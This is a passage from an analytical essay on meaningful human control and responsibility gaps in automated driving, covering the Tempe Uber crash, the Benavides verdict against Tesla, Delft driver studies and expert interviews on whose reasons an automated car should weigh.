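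The Tempe crash is therefore weak evidence of a culpability gap, since several people seem to have been at fault. It is better evidence of a gap in active responsibility, because Uber could detect when its operators were not watching the road but rarely checked.

### Grading tracing with the evaluation cascade

In *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019) proposed grading tracing instead of answering yes or no. Their evaluation cascade scores those involved from 0 to 5 on four aspects: operational control of the vehicle, human involvement, the ability to understand and use the system, and understanding of their own moral responsibility.

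The method takes the highest score on each aspect. It then goes through the aspects in order and carries forward the lower of the current score and the previous result, so that a weakness early on limits everything after it. The final grade is therefore the lowest of the four highest scores:

grade = min(max A, max B, max C, max D)

Calvert and colleagues scored a car that either a person or software can drive at 5 for operational control, 4 for involvement and 2 for each of the other aspects, which gives it a grade of 2.

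The table applies the method to Tempe with illustrative scores. The software gets the credit for operational control because it was driving.

| | A. Operational control | B. Involvement | C. Understanding and use | D. Sense of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | 5 | – | – | – |
| Operator | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Uber's engineers | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Uber's managers | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
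| State officials | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest score | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Carried forward | 5 | 4 | 4 | **4** |

Although the operator knew the system, she scores low on understanding and use because she did not keep watching it. The engineers score low on responsibility because their design relied on her as the main safeguard in an emergency.

The resulting grade is 4 out of 5, although nobody in the table scores above 2 on both understanding and responsibility. The cascade combines the engineers' understanding with the operator's sense of responsibility as if they belonged to one person, which tracing should rule out. One repair would be to take the lower of each person's scores on those two aspects and then use the highest of these, which would give Tempe a 2.

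Even the repaired grade depends heavily on the judgments used to calculate it. If the engineers' score for responsibility rose from 2 to 4, the grade would rise to 4, and it is difficult to establish after a crash what engineers felt responsible for.

### The Benavides verdict

A civil jury in Miami divided liability for a later crash between the driver and the manufacturer, whereas prosecutors in the Tempe case charged only one person. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it with his foot on the accelerator.

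On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

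The jury's percentages determine how much each party pays. Moral responsibility need not add up to 100%, since a driver and an engineer can each be fully to blame for their own part in a crash. The jury also held a company liable, whereas tracing requires a person. The verdict does not establish whether anyone at Tesla both understood how drivers would use Autopilot and saw it as their own duty to prevent misuse. Punitive damages are closer to blame than compensation is, because they punish conduct, but the jury imposed these on Tesla too.

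### Whether liability closes the gaps

If the law can always make somebody pay, there may seem to be no responsibility gap. Legislators could make manufacturers pay for every crash their software causes, even if nobody was at fault.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that asking who pays is narrower than asking who is responsible and how to prevent the harm. An insurer can pay for a crash it did not help cause. Liability also normally requires provable harm. An Uber operator who watched her phone throughout an uneventful trip put people at risk, but nobody had an injury to sue over. A rich company may also treat damages as a cost of doing business.

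The prospect of paying damages might still persuade a company to put someone in charge of preventing crashes. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that liability can influence behaviour and that lawmakers may need to reform it. But liability is then a means of encouraging active responsibility, and someone still has to check whether it has worked at a particular company.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller took a different sceptical position in 2016. They accepted that culpability gaps exist but argued that these gaps need not worry us. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. In their view, the same can be true of autonomous systems if the technology reduces the overall risk, minimises the risk to each person and fails as rarely as is technically feasible.

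Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable. But they object that bridges have established standards of care, and the dispute is about whether AI can have similar ones. They also fear that a standard of technical feasibility would let engineers decide whether they had done enough, and engineers might honestly believe they had when a well-informed public would disagree. In medical negligence cases, courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions, partly because those opinions can reflect the profession's own interests.

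The comparison with bridges does not excuse the crash in Tempe, where Uber had dropped the precaution of a second operator. Uber brought the second operator back and started monitoring operators' attention in real time only after the crash. The comparison better fits a mature driverless service whose cars crash rarely and in ways nobody could have foreseen. A culpability gap may be acceptable there, but the company would still owe the victim an explanation and have a duty to prevent the next crash.

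*Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* likewise distinguishes writers who doubt that the gaps exist from those who accept them without much concern. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept defective and proposes two more precise ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. This criticism weakens Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's position less than it may seem to, since they also believe that a single label has covered several different problems.

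### Drivers as scapegoats

Tracing might also make it too easy to find a responsible person. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of an operator who takes the blame for something they had little power to control. The operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. A manufacturer could put someone in the driver's seat, have them sign a form accepting responsibility, and declare that its vehicle satisfied tracing.

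Santoni de Sio and Mecacci intend tracing to prevent both scapegoating and impunity. The requirement of ability is the main safeguard against scapegoating, because signing a document does not help anyone react faster. Drivers can need from 2 to 26 seconds to take over, according to research cited by Calvert and colleagues. If a car gives its driver less time than she needs, she cannot be the person who satisfies the tracing condition.

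Tracing applies to each relevant action of the system. The Tempe operator could answer for not watching the road, but not for the one-second suppression of braking or the deactivated Volvo systems, because those were Uber's decisions. For those, tracing must lead to someone at Uber. If it doesn't, the condition fails, however culpable the operator was.

These replies don't remove the danger entirely. The condition requires only one qualified person for each action, so a company could still choose the most junior employee who qualifies. Ability is also hard to judge in advance. The Tempe operator would probably have had time to react if she had been watching, but it is unclear how long anyone can keep watching a car that almost never needs them to intervene.

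## Whether drivers of partly automated cars have meaningful control

Researchers at Delft have tried to measure whether ordinary drivers satisfy the tracking and tracing conditions, first by rereading interviews with Tesla owners and then in a driving simulator. Both projects studied level 2 automation with small, unrepresentative samples, but the results give some idea of where a driver's control fails and how hard it is to measure.

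### Whether the car did what its driver expected

The Tesla owners used Autopilot, mostly on motorways, and Full Self-Driving Beta, an early-access version of Tesla's software that also drove in cities. Tesla warned Beta users that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". Sina Nordhoff and other researchers had interviewed 103 of these drivers over Zoom for earlier work, recruiting them mainly through Tesla groups on social media. The interviews lasted 78 minutes on average and did not include questions about meaningful human control.

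Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the 99 usable transcripts in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*. They used a program to find passages in which a word for a manoeuvre, such as "brake", came within 20 words of a word for a feeling, such as "safe" or "trust". They then judged whether the car had done what the driver expected, which they treated as tracking the driver's reasons, and whether the driver felt good or bad about it.

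In each cell below, the first figure is the number of passages in which the car tracked the driver's reasons, and the second is the number in which it did not.

| Manoeuvre | Felt safe | Felt unsafe | Trusted the car | Lacked trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 2 / 2 | 0 / 8 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 4 |
| Braking | 19 / 7 | 0 / 21 | 8 / 2 | 1 / 5 |
| Changing lanes | 9 / 4 | 0 / 5 | 4 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
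| Keeping in lane | 11 / 0 | 0 / 3 | 9 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Total | 41 / 13 | 0 / 37 | 22 / 2 | 1 / 9 |

Drivers never described feeling unsafe when the car had done what they expected. When it had not, they still described feeling safe in 13 of 50 passages. Some felt safe because they could easily step in. One kept his foot near the accelerator so he could override sudden braking, and another braked himself whenever the car approached a stop sign too fast.

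The zero in the "felt unsafe" column is weaker evidence than it looks, because both judgments came from the same passage. A driver's complaint that the car brakes frighteningly hard is evidence both that the car failed to track his reasons and that he felt unsafe. The 13 exceptions, where the two judgments differed, are more informative. They show that a driver's sense of safety is a poor guide to whether the car is doing what the driver wants.

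One of those exceptions also raises a doubt about the measure. A driver was puzzled when Autopilot moved into a lane that didn't look any faster, but ten seconds later it was the faster lane. Suryana and colleagues counted this as a failure to track because the car had not done what he expected. On the normative reading that Veluwenkamp defends, the car may have responded to a good reason that the driver hadn't noticed. Matching the driver's expectations is closer to the motivating reading, so these counts are weak evidence about tracking in the sense the theory seems to need.

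### Four safety features

A longer analysis of the same interviews appeared as a journal article in 2025 and as a chapter of Suryana's (2026) dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, which he defended at Delft in June. This time he looked at four safety features: automatic emergency braking, collision warnings, blind spot monitoring and the steering corrections that keep a car in its lane. He also added a second party, the manufacturer. He counted a feature as meeting Tesla's expectations if the driver's account matched Tesla's published description, and as meeting the driver's if the driver felt safe or trusted it.

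Lane keeping and blind spot monitoring satisfied both parties in more than 80% of the passages that mentioned them. One driver with no peripheral vision on her right side relied on the blind spot display to avoid merging into other cars. Emergency braking and collision warnings satisfied both parties less often. They prevented some crashes, but drivers also described cars braking for obstacles that weren't there and, in one case, failing to react to a piece of wood on a motorway.

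Drivers were never happy with a feature that failed to do what Tesla described, and some features that worked as described also fell short of what drivers wanted. For example, cars warned of vehicles 200 metres ahead that would obviously be gone by the time the car reached them, or stayed in their lane but passed parked cars too closely for comfort. A test against the manufacturer's specification alone would have missed these problems.

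### Drivers who accept responsibility and stop watching

To assess tracing, Suryana examined whether the driver meets its criteria, because Tesla assigns responsibility to the driver. He derived the criteria from Tesla's instructions. Drivers should know that they must stay alert and keep both hands on the wheel, should be able to correct the car, and should accept responsibility for its operation.

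Nineteen drivers agreed that they had to maintain control and responsibility, and one remarked that he would lose in court if he blamed Autopilot. Driving habits were more mixed. Thirty-nine drivers mentioned driving with both hands on the wheel, and 13 mentioned driving with one. Some rested a hand on the rim mainly because its weight satisfied the sensor that checks for a driver.

Drivers' attention depended heavily on which system was driving. When asked whether they stayed alert, 26 drivers mentioned the difference between Autopilot and the Beta, and 28 did so when asked whether they were ready to correct the car. They generally described themselves as relaxed with Autopilot on a motorway and very watchful with the Beta in town. One said that he no longer paid full attention on roads he knew. So the drivers supervised the less reliable software more carefully, and they became less ready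 to step in as the software needed less correction.

Suryana concludes that Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta do not fully satisfy the requirements of meaningful human control. Tracking failed in bad weather, on poorly marked roads and in some emergencies, and tracing failed because drivers' vigilance depended on how risky the drive felt. He adds that this conclusion was predictable, since Tesla gives the driver all the formal responsibility while the software's reasoning stays opaque. He finds value in the details of how control fails, especially the evidence that drivers can fully accept responsibility and still stop watching.

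The evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion about tracing, though. The interviews show that the person Tesla names does not reliably qualify, but they can't rule out that somebody at Tesla does, which would be enough to satisfy the tracing condition.

The criteria are also debatable. Where drivers put their hands shows whether they follow instructions more than what they know, and a driver who steers with one hand may understand the software well. Dutch drivers who take both hands off the wheel, as the RDW now allows, would also fail that criterion. The findings about attention don't depend on hand position and seem more reliable. Tesla had admitted beta users partly on the basis of their safety scores, so their lapses are unlikely to be the result of selecting careless drivers.

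Suryana suggests that cars should prompt drivers more strictly on motorways, where they relax, and less strictly in towns, where the traffic keeps them busy. He also wants checks on drivers' engagement that are harder to fool than a sensor in the steering wheel.

### Steering together and taking turns

Interviews depend on memory, and the researchers had no record of what the cars had actually done. In May 2026, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, published an experiment that recorded drivers' behaviour as well as their impressions. It compared two ways of dividing the steering between a driver and software:

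- In haptic shared control, both apply force to the steering wheel at the same time. The driver feels the software's intention as a pull on the wheel and can go along with it or push against it.
- In traded control, the software steers alone until the driver pushes with a torque above 0.2 newton metres, which is roughly a 100-gram weight hanging from the rim. The software then lets go completely. It takes over again gradually once the driver's push has stayed below that level for more than a second.

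Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36, recruited from Delft's students and researchers, drove along a simulated two-lane country road in a virtual reality headset. The car held a constant 50 km/h, and they could only steer. They had to repeatedly move into the opposite lane to pass slower traffic while avoiding oncoming vehicles. Each drive took a little under two minutes. After practising, everybody drove once manually and then four times in each automated mode, in random order.

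On every automated drive, the software failed without warning. It steered towards one of the motorcyclists as if it had not detected that rider, and would cause a collision unless the driver intervened. That motorcyclist's position changed from drive to drive. The researchers had told participants that the software might make such mistakes and that they needed to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

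After each automated drive, the participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five came from a list of properties that Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had derived from tracking and tracing. One property, for example, is that people and machine should have compatible pictures of the situation, and another is that people should have the ability and authority to control the outcome. The other two statements concerned safety and trust. The simulator also recorded how people drove, including how hard they pushed and how often they pushed in the opposite direction to the software.

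### What differed between the modes

The table compares traded control with shared control. Behaviour differences are in standard deviations, and rating differences are in points on the ten-point scale. The rating differences come from Suryana, whose dissertation includes an earlier version of the analysis.

| Measure | Traded compared with shared control | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour** | | |
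| Reaction time after the failure | +1.33 | < 0.001 |
| Strongest push on the wheel | +0.57 | < 0.001 |
| Number of takeovers | −1.37 | < 0.001 |
| Shortest time to collision | −0.35 | 0.03 |
| Conflict between driver's and software's force | −0.10 | 0.42 |
| Jerkiness of the car's path | −0.10 | 0.36 |
| Deviation from the software's path | −0.10 | 0.48 |
| Steering reversals | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| **Ratings** | | |
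| I had sufficient control | −1.03 | < 0.01 |
| I understood the car | −0.85 | < 0.01 |
| We were working together | −0.79 | < 0.01 |
| The car understood me | −0.38 | 0.15 |
| I felt responsible | −0.28 | 0.21 |
| I felt safe | −1.17 | < 0.01 |
| I trusted the car | −0.68 | 0.02 |

Shared control was rated better than traded control on most measures. People felt about one point more in control when they steered together with the software, and they reported understanding the software better. In written comments, some complained that abrupt takeovers in traded control made them readjust to manual steering.

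The behavioural advantage is less certain than it appears in the table. The two largest differences are in reaction time and takeovers, which George and colleagues had to define differently for each mode, so the definitions may account for some of the difference. In traded control, a takeover happened when the driver's push made the software give up control. In shared control the software never gives up control, so they counted each moment at which the driver and the software began to push against each other. The difference in time to collision is no longer statistically significant in Suryana's dissertation, which applies a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests. The cleanest result is therefore that drivers pushed harder in traded control.

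The comparison of ratings was exploratory. George and colleagues had made no predictions about it and didn't correct for multiple comparisons. They present the whole experiment as a trial of a method, using deliberately simple versions of both modes. A commercial system with audible warnings might do better or worse than either mode.

Participants' ratings of how responsible they felt hardly differed between the modes and were fairly high in both. According to George and colleagues, telling people that they were responsible was enough to make them feel responsible, even though the system's limits may have reduced their ability to act on that responsibility. But some participants wrote that they felt less responsible on quiet stretches of road, and one felt less responsible in shared control when the steering wheel seemed to force a move.

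These comments fit the pattern in the Tesla interviews. A proposition attached to Suryana's dissertation holds that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If that is right, it is a problem for level 2 cars, because manufacturers are trying to make them feel safe. The obvious remedy is a car that needs more interventions, but George and colleagues point out that such a car may also be more dangerous.

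### Reading control from behaviour

Regulators and manufacturers would find it convenient to measure meaningful human control from a car's data instead of questioning drivers. To test whether this might work, George and colleagues predicted 15 links between drivers' behaviour and their ratings. For example, they expected people who fought the software less to feel better understood by it, and people who took over more often to feel more responsible.

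The data confirmed one of the 15. The more the driver's force conflicted with the software's, the less the driver felt that the car understood them (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). None of the behavioural measures predicted whether drivers felt that they understood the car or were working together with it. Takeovers and deviation from the software's path, the two measures chosen for responsibility, did not predict how responsible drivers felt. The experiment had only 24 participants, so it could easily have missed weaker links.

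Unexpectedly, people who reacted later to the failure reported more control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014). Complacency might explain this, since people who feel in control may relax and react late. George and colleagues doubt it, because shared control had both the higher ratings and the faster reactions. But that compares the modes, and the correlation already accounts for mode, so complacency could still play a role within each. They suggest instead that late reactions require larger corrections, which feel more like being in control. The correlation may also be due to chance, since it isn't significant under the dissertation's stricter threshold.

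Suryana concludes that driving data can capture aspects of tracking at the level of particular events, but that behaviour alone is not enough to infer tracing. The focus on events seems sensible, because most of the measures summarised a whole drive, whereas participants commented on particular moments, such as a return to the lane that came too early. An average over 100 seconds can hide a two-second conflict between the software and the driver.

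His claim about tracking still overstates the evidence. He writes that steering forces, conflicts, reaction times and interventions were closely linked to perceived control and trust, but the data supported only one predicted link, which concerned feeling understood. A conflict of forces also can't show whether the driver or the software was right. In the simulator, the driver was pushing away from a motorcyclist. If a driver steered towards one and the software resisted, the data could show just as much conflict, but the software would be responding to the better reason.

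The claim about tracing has a stronger basis than this one experiment, because two drivers can behave identically but differ in what they know. Suppose both brake in time for a pedestrian. One understands that the software sometimes misses people and that she must answer for it if it does. The other believes the car would have stopped anyway and that Tesla would be to blame if it hadn't. Their pedal and steering data would be the same, but only the first driver could satisfy the tracing condition.

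### Feeling in control and being in control

If researchers can't tell from drivers' behaviour what they know and accept, they have to ask them. The answers are more useful for some parts of control than for others.

Asking drivers works best for finding out whether they are aware of their responsibility, because awareness is a state of mind. Their answers are much weaker evidence of ability. Drivers can't know from experience how quickly they would react to a failure they have never met, and the participants who felt most in control were, if anything, slower to react. For knowledge, the reliability of drivers' answers is somewhere in between. A driver may sincerely report understanding the car, but only a test would show whether she knows what it does at a junction with faded markings.

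Drivers can feel that a car understands them when it doesn't. The software in the simulator followed a path recorded in advance and never adapted to anyone, yet participants agreed with the statement "the car understood me" to different degrees, depending on how much the wheel resisted them. George and colleagues infer that designers could create a sense of mutual understanding just by tuning the steering. A manufacturer could presumably increase the sense of control in the same way and score well on a questionnaire without giving drivers any more influence over the car. George and colleagues say that perceived control doesn't demonstrate that the conditions for meaningful human control are met.

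The admissions in the Tesla interviews are fairly good evidence that some drivers were not supervising properly, because someone who admits to looking at the scenery has little reason to make it up. Assurances of being always fully alert are poor evidence that the other drivers were supervising properly, since a driver who says this may be giving the answer that Tesla's instructions call for.

### The people nobody asked

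All of this research examines control from the driver's perspective. The 2025 analysis of the Tesla interviews covered the manufacturer only through its published descriptions of its features. The motorcyclist in the simulator was a programmed figure whose reasons were not part of the measurements. The researchers acknowledge this gap and recommend that later studies include other road users, regulators and designers.

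The omission affects the results as well as their scope. One Tesla driver said he didn't fully trust the car because it would "just slam on the brakes" when it saw a pedestrian on a crossing. Suryana and colleagues counted this among the cases in which the car failed to track the driver's reasons, which is fair as a description of his expectations. But the pedestrian had a reason to want the car to stop, and on the normative reading the driver did too. Another driver felt unsafe because the car wouldn't speed up with the traffic around it, but a cyclist on the same road might have welcomed the slower speed. If only drivers' expectations are considered, both cases count as failures of tracking, even if the car was responding to someone else's, possibly better, reasons.

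## Whose reasons count and where they conflict

Whether an automated vehicle meets the tracking condition depends on whose reasons count. A car that brakes for a pedestrian, for instance, may disappoint its driver but still respond to a good reason. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* notes that the theory of meaningful human control does not settle whose reasons are relevant. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) calls this question, along with what to do when reasons conflict, a primary challenge for the tracking condition. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio warn that a vague notion of relevance invites arbitrary design choices. For example, an engineer has to set a passing distance even if nobody has decided whose comfort it should serve.

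### What makes a person's reasons relevant

A person's reasons might count because the vehicle affects her, because she has authority over it or over the road, because she will have to answer for what it does, or because of the risks she has agreed to. A pedestrian who never chose to encounter the vehicle and an owner who paid for it are good test cases for these criteria.

The easiest ground to defend for counting someone's reasons is that the car affects them. The pedestrian could lose her life and the owner could lose a few minutes, so both count, and how much each could lose gives a first idea of how much their reasons should count. But this ground covers a great many people, including residents who hear the car, drivers who have to wait behind it, and a shopkeeper who loses trade if it takes another route. It also seems to leave out the official who set the speed limit but never uses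 the street, unless her reasons are really those of the people the limit protects.

If authority determined whose reasons count, the official's reasons would count again. A council may set the speed limit, and an owner may choose where her car goes. The pedestrian has no authority over the car, so her reasons would count only through rules that other people made for her. This works at a crossing where the law gives her priority, but it works badly on a road where no rule limits how close to the kerb a car may pass. Paying for the car also gives the owner less authority than it may seem to. She can hold the manufacturer to its promises about what the car will do, but it could not sell her a right to frighten pedestrians, because it never had that right.

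Responsibility is better suited to deciding who must make sure that the car responds to a small child at the kerb than to deciding whose reasons count. If it decided whose reasons count, the child's would count for nothing, because a small child can't answer for anything, while those of the manufacturer's managers would count for a great deal, which is an odd result. Tracing identifies who must make sure that the car responds to the child, which fits Veluwenkamp's suggestion that tracing alone should assign responsibility.

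The owner of an automated car accepted the terms of use and benefits from the car, while the pedestrian agreed to nothing. Both have reasons that count, but the pedestrian plausibly has the stronger objection, because someone who knowingly takes on a risk for her own benefit has less ground to object to it. A manufacturer could reply that the pedestrian accepts the risks of traffic whenever she leaves the house, but she can hardly avoid streets, and nobody offered her a choice about which software would drive on them. Still, a strict requirement of consent would also rule out human drivers, who can't ask everyone on the pavement either. The owner's consent is only as good as her understanding of the car, and it doesn't cover a child in the back seat.

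No single ground for counting a person's reasons is enough, mainly because different grounds suit different questions. Being affected seems the right test of whether someone's reasons count at all. Authority matters once the people affected disagree and someone has to set a rule. Consent changes how strongly a person can object.

Some of a relevant stakeholder's reasons may not count. In an example from Kozlovski, an automated vehicle might follow its passenger's choice of destination but ignore her goal of causing a traffic jam by driving slowly in the left lane.

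### Thirteen kinds of reason

In *Reasons and principles for automated vehicle decisions in ethically ambiguous everyday scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues at Delft (2026) report asking people who work on automated vehicles what a car should respond to. They invited 35 experts and interviewed 18, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. The paper gives the number of countries as seven, which is correct for the experts invited, but the participants it lists worked in only four: seven in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in the United Kingdom and one in Israel. Their fields included motion planning, human factors, ethics and law.

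The interviewer began by asking the experts open questions about what an automated vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre, including which moral aspects, and how these might affect the plan. The researchers sorted the answers into 13 categories and placed the behaviour the experts described at four levels: Michon's strategic, tactical and operational levels, with norms and values above them.

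| Category | Example of what an expert wanted | Levels at which it came up |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Leave extra room where the view is blocked | All four |
| Rule compliance | Obey signals and signs | Norms, tactical, operational |
| Fairness | Protect people equally, whatever their wealth | Norms, strategic, tactical |
| Interaction management | Slow down visibly, so that a pedestrian knows she can cross | Norms, strategic, tactical |
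| Cultural adaptation | Give way as local people expect | Norms, strategic, tactical |
| Social appropriateness | Avoid movements that feel threatening | Norms, tactical |
| Environmental impact | Keep traffic flowing to cut emissions | Norms, strategic |
| Efficiency | Consider the passenger's wish to arrive sooner | Strategic, tactical |
| Comfort | Avoid harsh braking | Strategic, tactical |
| Acceptance | Drive in a way that passengers find reassuring over time | Strategic, tactical |
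| Continuous control | Keep monitoring the road on routine stretches | Operational |
| Control transition | Warn the driver in good time before handing back control | Operational |
| Vigilance and readiness | Don't rely on the driver to stay alert | Operational |

The list of categories seems fairly stable for this group of people, since the last four interviews added nothing new. The assignment of reasons to levels is less certain. Before discussing their differences, the researchers measured how well their sorting matched using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Pairs of coders reached 0.77 for moral reasons and 0.62 for tactical ones, but only 0.11 to 0.22 for strategic reasons and 0.00 to 0.18 for operational ones. They then talked until they agreed. A software team deciding whether "arrive sooner" is a strategic or a tactical reason could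 easily reach a different answer, which matters if the software prioritizes reasons by level.

Experts also interpreted the same category in opposite ways. Several treated obeying traffic rules as a moral baseline. A safety consultant thought a car should obey the law at roundabouts even where local drivers don't, but also thought that matching the speed of traffic can be safer than keeping strictly to the limit.

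### The car behind the cyclist

The interviewer then showed a short video in which a passenger is on the way to an important meeting and will arrive on time, in 20 minutes, if the car keeps its speed. The car comes up behind a cyclist travelling half as fast. Solid double yellow lines prohibit crossing into the opposite lane, which is currently empty, but no safe place to pass is in sight.

The experts were first asked what everyone in the scene *would* do, and only some went on to say what the car *should* do. The paper gives no total for these opinions, but its text identifies six experts who thought that the car should overtake and one, the only specialist in the law on automated vehicles, who thought that it should stay behind. The six argued that staying behind would hold up traffic, frustrate passengers and cause other risks, and three of them added that a car following closely can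 make a cyclist uncomfortable or stressed. A few others predicted what would happen without saying what the car should do, but also thought that crossing the lines could be justified.

Experts who expected the car to stay behind mostly cited safety or the car's programming to obey the law. Five described a human driver taking over and passing the cyclist. Whether that is possible depends on the level of automation, which the description of the video doesn't specify. In a driverless taxi nobody could take over, so somebody would have to decide in advance whether the software may cross the lines.

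Next came a ranking. Suryana's dissertation prints the wording, which gave each of three people one intention. The passenger wanted to pass in order to reach the office on time. The cyclist wanted a safe distance from the car. The road policymaker wanted both of them to stay in their lanes for everyone's safety. The experts ranked whose intentions should matter most:

| | First | Second | Third |
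|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Road policymaker | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Passenger | 0 | 7 | 10 |

One expert declined to rank them, arguing that legal and safety obligations should decide the matter rather than preferences. Those who ranked the cyclist first mostly cited cyclists' lack of protection. Those who ranked the policymaker first tended to say that policymakers represent the public interest, or that common rules keep everyone's behaviour predictable.

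Suryana and colleagues inferred an order of priority for safety, legality, efficiency and comfort from the experts' open answers; the experts did not rank the four themselves. Safety came first and was not negotiable. Legality mattered, but many experts would set a rule aside if doing so was safe and kept traffic moving. Efficiency and comfort were legitimate aims only if safety didn't suffer, and the interviews don't clearly show which of the two mattered more.

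The ranking of people is also less informative than it looks, because the wording tied the cyclist to safety and the passenger to punctuality. An expert who valued safety over punctuality therefore had to rank the cyclist above the passenger. The result might have been different if the passenger had been on the way to hospital and the cyclist had wanted room to ride beside a friend. One industry expert ranked the cyclist first despite having said earlier in the interview that a car should give priority to its occupants in uncertain situations.

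All of these answers came from 18 experts speaking for cyclists, policymakers and passengers. None was interviewed as a cyclist, and none worked for a road authority. An expert who says that a cyclist would rather be passed than followed is guessing about someone else's experience. Suryana and colleagues describe the results as mainly Western and recommend that later studies include regulators, insurers and urban planners.

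### From the interviews to principles

Suryana and colleagues derive three principles for cases like this one:

1. The safety of the most vulnerable road users always comes before the interests of better protected people, including the car's occupants.
2. The car obeys the law by default. It may deviate within narrow limits if strict obedience would endanger vulnerable people or harm collective interests, for example by causing confusion or indirect risks, and only if safety can be fully maintained.
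3. Any deviation must serve the public good and not just the convenience of the occupants.

An earlier version, *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025), put safety first without singling out vulnerable people. As long as the car stayed safe, it favoured pragmatic action wherever strict rule-following got in the way of comfort, efficiency or environmental quality. The 2026 version adds an analysis of the ranking and no longer treats the passenger's convenience as a sufficient reason to break a rule.

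The new principles still don't settle whether the car may overtake. The third makes permission depend on the purpose of crossing the lines, but the car moves in the same way whether it is saving its passenger three minutes or relieving the drivers behind, so almost any developer could cite the flow of traffic. The second principle may be too strict to permit overtaking here. Road authorities often paint solid lines where drivers can't see far enough ahead, and the video shows no safe place to pass, so it is hard to see how a car could "fully" maintain safety while driving on the wrong side of the road. Most of the experts who wanted it to overtake would presumably accept some small risk, but the principles don't specify how much. Suryana and colleagues had already worked on algorithms that score possible manoeuvres, but they had not yet built these principles into them. To do so, they would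 have to put a number on the acceptable risk.

### What the public says about crashes

Researchers have mostly asked the public about crashes. In 2016 Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published a series of surveys in *Science* under the title *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. Respondents approved of cars that would minimise deaths, even by sacrificing their own passengers, and liked the idea of other people buying them, but they preferred a car for themselves that would protect its passengers. They also disliked the idea of a law requiring cars to minimise deaths, and the researchers warned that such a law could lead to more deaths if it put people off buying safer vehicles.

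Most people are sometimes pedestrians and sometimes passengers, and the survey suggests that they would set different priorities in each role. Asking road users for their priorities is therefore not enough without knowing which role they have in mind when they answer.

In the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018, millions of people in 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions about crash dilemmas. They chose, for example, whether a car with failed brakes should hit an old person or a child. Across the world, people tended to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences varied by culture. The preference for sparing the young, for instance, was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. Participants volunteered, so the results don't represent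 any country's population, but they make it doubtful that everyone would support a single worldwide ranking of whom to spare.

Björn Meder and colleagues reported in 2019 that many people judging collisions with uncertain outcomes regarded braking in lane as a reasonable default, even where swerving would have reduced the expected harm. According to Suryana and colleagues' summary, P. Liu and J. Liu found in 2021 that participants favoured cars programmed to protect their occupants at all costs. That is almost the reverse of the Delft experts' ranking, but the questions differed too much for a fair comparison, because the experts weighed a late arrival against a cyclist's safety, while the participants considered cases with lives at stake on both sides.

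### Crash dilemmas or ordinary driving

These surveys are based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Philosophers have argued for a decade about whether such cases help with automated vehicles.

Critics of trolley cases object first that they rarely occur, since a car seldom has exactly two options, each fatal to somebody. In 2016 Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids added that trolley cases treat outcomes as known, whereas a car has to act on probabilities, and that they set aside questions of legal and moral responsibility that designers can't ignore. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 for studying mundane situations instead, such as approaching a crosswalk with a poor view or turning left across oncoming traffic. Human drivers decide what to do in these situations one at a time,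 but a slight preference in software for traffic flow over caution will be repeated by every car that runs it, at thousands of crossings a day.

Suryana and colleagues take this side. They also note that official safety benchmarks don't test situations where people's interests conflict. UN guidelines compare an automated vehicle with a "competent and careful" human driver in technically demanding situations, such as another car cutting in, where avoiding a collision is good for everyone.

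Geoff Keeling's 2020 paper, *Why trolley problems matter for the ethics of automated vehicles*, defends trolley cases, although Suryana and colleagues list him among the critics of such cases. The paper rejects, among other arguments, the claim that these cases won't happen. Cases that are rare for one driver may not be rare for a fleet that covers hundreds of millions of miles. A defender can also argue that the cases don't need to be realistic, because an artificial case, like a laboratory experiment, holds everything else fixed and so shows which factor makes the difference.

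The Delft principles show why this is useful. The first is to "always" prioritize the most vulnerable person, which is easy to accept when the passenger would lose only a few minutes. But if the car can avoid a cyclist only by hitting a wall at a speed likely to kill the passenger, the principle, read literally, requires it to hit the wall. The 12 experts who ranked the cyclist first might agree, but their responses to the video don't show whether they would, and the one who would protect occupants in uncertain situations might not.

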